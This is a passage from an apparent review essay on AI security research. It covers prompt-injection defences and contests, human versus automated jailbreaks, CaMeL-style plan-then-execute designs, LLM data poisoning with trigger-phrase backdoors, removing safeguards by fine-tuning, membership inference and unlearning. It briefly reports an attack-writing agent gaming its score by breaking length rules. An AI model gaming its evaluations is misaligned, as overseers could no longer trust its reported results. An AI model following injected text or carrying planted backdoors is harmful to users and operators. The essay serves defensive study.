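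The study tested whether each defence could be broken, with no artificial limit on computing power, so it provides much less evidence about how hard each one was to break. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 attempts with no defence and 46 with PIGuard, both manageable numbers for a serious attacker. In one contest challenge, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. In another, Spotlighting seemed to raise the share from 28.8% to 43.7% on the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of these comparisons covers one task and one attacker goal, and the contestants varied greatly in skill. But the MELON figures suggest that a defence can fail against the best attacker and still slow down most of the others.

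### Do people still find better attacks than algorithms?

Rando and colleagues call it "perhaps most telling" that manual attacks on language models outperform automated ones. The contest offers the most direct evidence. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of model, defence and task. People succeeded on all 29, while the search succeeded on 69%.

However, this compares a single run of one algorithm with hundreds of people, and a scenario counted as broken if any of them broke it. Nasr and colleagues think that several runs would have helped the search considerably. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than it did. So although a crowd of motivated people easily beat the algorithm, a typical participant probably did not.

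Automated attacks have improved since then. In *Claudini*, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write and refine attack algorithms. The best ones succeeded every time against the 70-billion-parameter MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier automated method. These attacks need full access to the model's internals, and most of the gains came from recombining known ideas. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that needs only the target's replies, as a step towards a standard jailbreak test. It succeeded up to 92.5% of the time against a commercial model with a hidden filter, compared with 27.5% for the better of two rival methods. These figures come from an LLM judge, and human checking lowered them.

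Neither study compared its algorithm with human attackers, so neither settles the question. *Claudini* does weaken the older claim that only a person can adapt an attack to a new defence. Panfilov and colleagues want agent-written attacks to become the minimum test for any new defence, which would make adaptive testing much cheaper. But the agents need supervision. In one run, an agent that could find no more real improvements began to game its score, for instance by using attack texts longer than the rules allowed.

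*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking of safeguards, offers some evidence about what human expertise adds. Jailbreaks that experts assembled from a pool of known techniques beat random combinations on every model. For the two weakest models, though, the experts and the random search did best in the same subject areas, so the experts seem to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently without finding new kinds. Both results are limited, because random combination is a weak automated baseline and experts who could use only existing techniques had little chance to invent anything. The claim that people find the worst failures was well supported when Rando and colleagues first made it in early 2025, but by late 2026 it is better described as untested against the strongest automated attackers.

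### Defence by design

Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences because their attacks would nearly always have failed against them. These defences don't rely on the model to recognise an injection. Debenedetti, Carlini, Tramèr and others presented the best-known example, CaMeL, in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

The basic idea is to settle what the agent will do before it reads anything an outsider could have written. A planner sees only the user's request and decides which tools to use and in what order. An isolated model reads any untrusted text the task requires and returns a result, which the planner can refer to by name without reading it. In the newsletter example, the plan would be to fetch the morning's messages, summarise them and show the summary to the user. Even if the isolated model follows the newsletter's instructions, no greeting is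 sent, because the plan contains no step for sending email.

This guarantees only that untrusted text, however clever, cannot change which actions the agent takes. Rando and colleagues say there is "little hope" of building defences on principled foundations without a limit on the attacker. Here the attacker may write anything, and the limit is on what the text can affect. Two of the position paper's four authors helped to design CaMeL within weeks of the first version, yet the 2026 version keeps the "little hope" sentence and does not mention CaMeL in its discussion of prompt injection.

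AgentDojo includes a much simpler defence on the same principle, in which the agent chooses its tools before it reads any untrusted data and can't add more later. An agent that has chosen only a tool for reading email can't send any. The defence cut the success rate of AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack on GPT-4o to 7.5%. It fails when the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues found in 17% of their tests. It also fails when the agent can't choose its tools in advance because what it reads determines what it should do next.

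Stricter isolation closes only some of these gaps. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one listing contains hidden text saying that its hotel is the best, the isolated model may recommend that hotel. The user then receives the attacker's answer even though the agent took exactly the planned steps. It is also harder to check whether this counts as a successful attack than to check whether an email was sent, so some of the difficulty with definitions returns.

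Nasr and colleagues write that plan-then-execute designs also suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do. They suggest testing these designs on tasks where the right next step depends on what the agent reads, because the guarantee is weakest there. A user who says "do what my manager asks in this email" wants the email to control the agent's actions, and no plan made before the agent reads it can fully provide for that.

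Even so, this is the strongest support so far for Rando and colleagues' proposal to work on well-defined sub-problems. Researchers chose one property, defined it precisely and built systems that have it, while most defences meant to stop injections in general failed under adaptive attack. The drawback is that much of what people want from agents lies outside the sub-problem.

### What happens to real agents

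Many companies already use agents without such guarantees and depend largely on the model's training. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, with Rando as a co-author) describes a large public contest that tested those models. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's reply to the user. In one scenario, an assistant was checking for urgent messages, and a fake marketing email had to make it mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave that message out of its summary.

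The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates describe typical attempts. A measure closer to worst-case robustness is the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, which was 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

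These rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because contestants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers would seldom have that information. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That seems too strong, since more skilled attackers might have succeeded more often with the same information. The differences between models are still informative, because each model faced thousands of attempts, most had a similar number of attackers, and contestants didn't know which model they were attacking.

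A smaller challenge had a more encouraging result. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, invited the public to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to trick it into revealing a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none succeeded. The assistant's only special protection was a few lines of instructions. If the emails had been independent attempts, all equally likely to succeed, zero successes in 6,000 would suggest a success rate below about 0.05%.

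The attempts were far from independent. At first the assistant read emails in batches, so a few obvious attacks made it suspicious of the rest, and after about 500 emails it wrote in its notes that this was probably a security exercise. Irarrázaval had also told it not to reply, to save money, so attackers got almost no feedback to improve on. The result is decent evidence that casual, one-shot attacks on a strong model usually fail, but we can learn little from it about attackers who can test and revise, as those who broke the twelve defences did.

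If developers try to close the gap by training agents on more attacks, the number of attacks may be a poor guide to how well the training works. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a November 2026 finding by researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, who used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers then retrained a copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three new attacks. At worst, an attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks and the other copy in 11. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

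Their explanation is that once a tool finds a trick that works, it keeps rewording it, so thousands of attacks may amount to only a few ideas. That is plausible, but the two collections came from different tools and may have differed in other ways. Forty tasks is also a small sample, and the researchers had picked tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten the original model. The result also doesn't mean that training on attacks made the model worse than no training, since the comparison is between two trained copies.

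The same team built a training method, PIPETTE, which rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check that each action serves the user's request. After this training, off-the-shelf attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. PIPETTE performed much better than most of the defences Nasr and colleagues broke, although the tests and models differ. Nobody has yet reported how well it resists a large group of people competing for prize money.

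## Poisoning, fine-tuning resistance, membership inference and unlearning

Jailbreaks and prompt injections attack a finished model through its input text. The position paper's other four cases concern training: what an attacker can plant in the data, what an attacker can undo by training the model further, and whether anyone can later detect or remove what the model learned. To answer these questions, researchers usually have to train other models for comparison. This is quick for a small image classifier, but a single training run for a leading language model can cost millions of dollars.

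### Poisoning

In the older version of poisoning, an attacker adds altered examples to a classifier's training set. For example, if every training photograph with a small yellow square in the corner is labeled "cat", the trained model may label any photograph with that square "cat". Researchers call this a backdoor and the square its trigger. They measure the attack's success by adding the square to new photographs and counting the wrong labels.

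With language models, attackers aim for more loosely defined behaviours, such as spreading misinformation when a trigger phrase appears. Rando and colleagues point out that developers explicitly train models not to do most of these things, so a backdoor has to survive training that works against it. Models also go through several stages of training, and a later stage can overwrite what a model learned from poisoned data in an earlier one. Rando and colleagues consider rigorous experiments on leading models infeasible, because these would require training the models from scratch, both with and without the poisoned data.

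Eight months after the first version of the position paper, Rando and Carlini co-authored *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025). The team trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker needs as models grow. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents, which few attackers could plant.

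The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each size was trained on the standard recommended amount of data, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which comes to 260 billion tokens for the largest model. The two smaller sizes were also trained on half and twice the recommended amount. Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran every combination three times.

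The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it without further training. They measured the perplexity of each model's output (how improbable the text is) with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. This design needs no LLM judge, and the same model without the trigger serves as the control, so no separate clean model is needed.

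Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data. Souly and colleagues also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data when they tried a backdoor that switches the model from English to German. The same was true when they poisoned the later fine-tuning of two chat models so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. For one of the chat models, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made very little difference.

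This is a good partial answer to the claim that rigorous experiments are unaffordable. Souly and colleagues did not test a leading model, but they varied model size about twentyfold and found that the number of poisoned documents required hardly changed. So it is reasonable to expect something similar in larger models, although this is an extrapolation.

The experiment provides less evidence about the other difficulties. Few attackers would go to this trouble just to make a model produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened. They acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete attack.

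Defenders also have an advantage against poisoning that they lack against jailbreaks, because a poisoner has to commit to the documents before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. Souly and colleagues give this as a reason for publishing their result. But the developer still has to find 250 documents among billions of words.

### Fine-tuning resistance

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it further on data of their choice. A few harmful examples can be enough to remove its refusals, so some researchers try to build models whose safeguards survive fine-tuning.

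An attacker who can change the model as well as its input is strictly stronger than one who can only alter an image. Testing is also harder because, according to Rando and colleagues, the tester has to search a space that often has 1,000 times as many dimensions and choose many more settings for the attack.

It is also unclear what "unfinetunable" should mean. In the 2025 version of their paper, Rando and colleagues note that anyone who has an open model's weights can edit them, so in one sense no open model is unfinetunable. On their account, the attacker succeeds only if the edits teach the model something new without making it worse at everything else, and both are hard to measure.

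Two defences from 2024 seemed to resist harmful fine-tuning. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise. Its inventors reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR, introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), applies a similar method to knowledge about weapons, then simulates fine-tuning attacks during training to make the safeguard withstand them. Its inventors tested it against 28 attacks and claimed resistance for up to 5,000 training steps.

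Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran some of the defense developers' own attacks using the developers' code. For RepNoise, their only change was to shuffle the fine-tuning data, and they ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

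TAR's inventors measured its success with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%. The defended model scored about 25% before any attack. When Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks, the best run of each brought the score above 60%, close to that of the original model. They traced part of TAR's apparent strength to instability in the first steps of fine-tuning, which a careful attacker can avoid. Some of the broken image defences had similarly obstructed the attacker's search without removing the weakness. TAR also cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 74.4% to 4.8%.

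Qi and colleagues ask for modest claims about restricted attackers, as Carlini, who co-wrote the re-evaluation, did in 2020. They compare such claims to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

The benchmark *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) partly defines success for these attacks. It counts a model as successfully tampered with if the model complies with more unsafe requests while largely keeping its general abilities. In the main results, an attack counts only if the model loses no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without this limit, one model looked very harmful after an attack, but its accuracy on the test had fallen from 59% to 18%, so it would have been of little use to an attacker.

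Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open models, five of which had added defences, and tried 40 settings for each attack on each model. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model assigns these scores, so the weaknesses of LLM judges still apply.

They also tried a much weaker attacker, limited to 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. A tuned version of the Booster defence cut the harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. It did little against the full-strength attack. Defences can therefore make measurable progress against a bounded attacker, as Rando and colleagues hoped for well-defined sub-problems, but real attackers have no reason to stop at 64 steps.

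Attackers may not need to train the model at all. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) raised attack success rates against safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, using well-known methods that involve no fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning covers only part of tamper resistance, since users can manipulate prompts or the model's internal activity with far fewer resources.

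The most promising defence is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that it doesn't have to be hidden later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did about as well on unrelated tasks. They also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences could withstand.

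O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and longer runs would cost little. They think an attacker's main obstacle may be getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also did not stop the models from using dangerous information in the prompt, and none of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a prompt.

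Filtering seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for shaping its behaviour. Other researchers found that filtering toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without having learned any particular fact.

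### Membership inference

People use membership inference to check, among other things, whether a model was trained on private or copyrighted material. In the older test of these attacks, researchers trained a model on a random half of a dataset, and the attacker had to tell that half (the members) from the other half (the non-members). Because the split was random, the attacker could tell them apart only by using the model.

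Rando and colleagues use Harry Potter to explain why this no longer works for language models. A model might be able to describe much of the plot without having been trained on the books, because it was trained on Wikipedia pages, reviews and fan discussions. Near-copies of a text also make it unclear what should count as a member. Since developers rarely disclose their data and may add newer material after the official cut-off date, researchers have no random set of non-members for comparison.

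Many researchers later tried to build such a set. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined eight of the resulting test sets in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. For each set, they built a "blind" attack that worked without using the model at all, and it beat the best published attack that relied on the model.

One of the sets, WikiMIA, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. The best published attack identified 43.2% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members. At the same error rate, a simple check of the dates mentioned in the text identified 52.3%, and a classifier based only on which words appeared identified 94.7%. Even a one-month gap produced differences in the text. Research papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times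 more likely than February's to contain "GPT-4" or one conference's template code.

Das and colleagues showed that these tests can't establish whether the published attacks extracted any information from the models, since an attack could get its score from differences between the two sets of text. They recommended going back to models with a known, random split between training and test data.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this on a large scale. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, each on a random half of a collection of web text. Most of these were reference models for an attack called LiRA. For any text x, some of the reference models had x in their training data and some did not. LiRA records the loss of each one on x, which is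 lower when the model finds the text more predictable, and then asks which group the target model resembles:

score(x) = p(target's loss on x | trained with x) / p(target's loss on x | trained without x)

A score above 1 points to membership. In a made-up example, the loss on x averages 2.9 for models trained with x and 3.0 for models trained without it. If the target model's loss on x is 2.9, x looks like a member, but the evidence is weak if losses in both groups typically vary by 0.3.

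Hayes and colleagues report AUC, the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen member higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. With 128 reference models and typical training, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise steadily with model size. It reached 0.797 for a model trained on its data ten times, which is unusual in large training runs.

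Many decisions about individual texts also flipped when Hayes and colleagues changed the random order of the training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set, 287 were not in it. Someone who wants to prove in court that a company trained on a particular book would need much better evidence.

This study restored a proper test for models that researchers train themselves. The test can't be used on a commercial model whose training data is secret, and few people could afford to train 128 reference models of that size. A random split also doesn't solve the Harry Potter problem, because a text can count as a non-member even if the training half contains a near-copy of it.

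The position paper is not quite consistent about membership inference. Its table leaves the cell for measuring harm and utility unticked, but the text says that it is "infeasible to properly evaluate" whether an attack succeeded. The most charitable reading is that the column is about judging harmful output, which membership inference doesn't require. The difficulty is getting the comparison data and models, which the table covers only partly, under the heading of delimiting data.

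### Unlearning

Machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of one data point from a trained model, so that the result was indistinguishable from a model trained on the same data without that point. Retraining from scratch without the point achieves this by definition, and exact methods exist for classifiers. Researchers could check an approximate method by running a membership inference attack on the deleted point.

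Developers of language models usually want to remove a whole topic, such as knowledge about bioweapons or the contents of the Harry Potter books. No list of data points corresponds exactly to a topic, so the old definition of unlearning doesn't apply directly. The topic also overlaps with knowledge the model should keep, such as ordinary virology. Rando and colleagues add that researchers now expect unlearning to hold against attackers who can fine-tune the model or alter its internal activity, so it faces all the problems of fine-tuning resistance.

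By 2024 several groups, including Łucki and co-authors, had shown that a model can retain information in its weights even when it fails to produce it. Qi and colleagues found clear examples when they re-evaluated TAR. An early version scored about 25% on the weapons-related biology test, no better than guessing. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored over 45% without any retraining. TAR's inventors fixed this in a second version, but that version often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?".

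The best test of unlearning so far comes from a study by O'Brien and colleagues that was mainly about something else. Its filtered models are close to what the old definition requires, which is models with the same design and amount of training, but trained without data on the topic. Researchers can therefore compare a model that has supposedly forgotten a topic with one that never learned it.

O'Brien and colleagues made this comparison with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on chosen subjects. Before any attack, the filtered and circuit-broken models looked similar, though circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions. They then fine-tuned both on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores on dangerous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. The articles could hardly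 have taught the circuit-broken model this biology, so it must have kept the knowledge after circuit breaking.

Even here the measurement needed care, because always choosing the longest answer on the original biology test scored 46%, compared with 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested each answer separately without showing the alternatives.

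The comparison relies on the filter to define the topic. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage, including plenty of harmless science. A different list would have produced a different reference model. This is less of a problem for comparing unlearning methods, which can all be measured against the same reference, than for promising the public that a model contains no knowledge of bioweapons.

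### What it costs to make the problems precise

Membership inference is the easiest of the four to make precise again, because researchers who control the training data know which examples are in it. However, each serious attack requires over a hundred extra models, and the results are about models built for the experiment. Poisoning can be nearly as precise if the attacker has a fixed number of documents and the backdoor has an easily measured effect. Researchers then have to leave out the more worrying behaviours or use extra compute to put each model through its later training.

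The old definition of unlearning, which compares the unlearned model with one trained without the data, can mostly be applied to a topic if a developer trains a second model on data filtered to remove that topic. But a developer able to train the second model may prefer to release it, since it would need no unlearning. The comparison is therefore more useful for research than as a routine check.

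Fine-tuning resistance takes much less compute to test, since the attacks run on existing models, but it is precisely defined only when the attacker's steps, data and tools are limited. As with the limit on pixel changes, a model that fails within these limits is clearly insecure. If it withstands 10,000 steps, the test shows only that an attacker needs more steps, more data or better tools.

The cost also limits who can do this research. Each of the three studies here that trained models from scratch involved the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and even these studies trained no model larger than 13 billion parameters.
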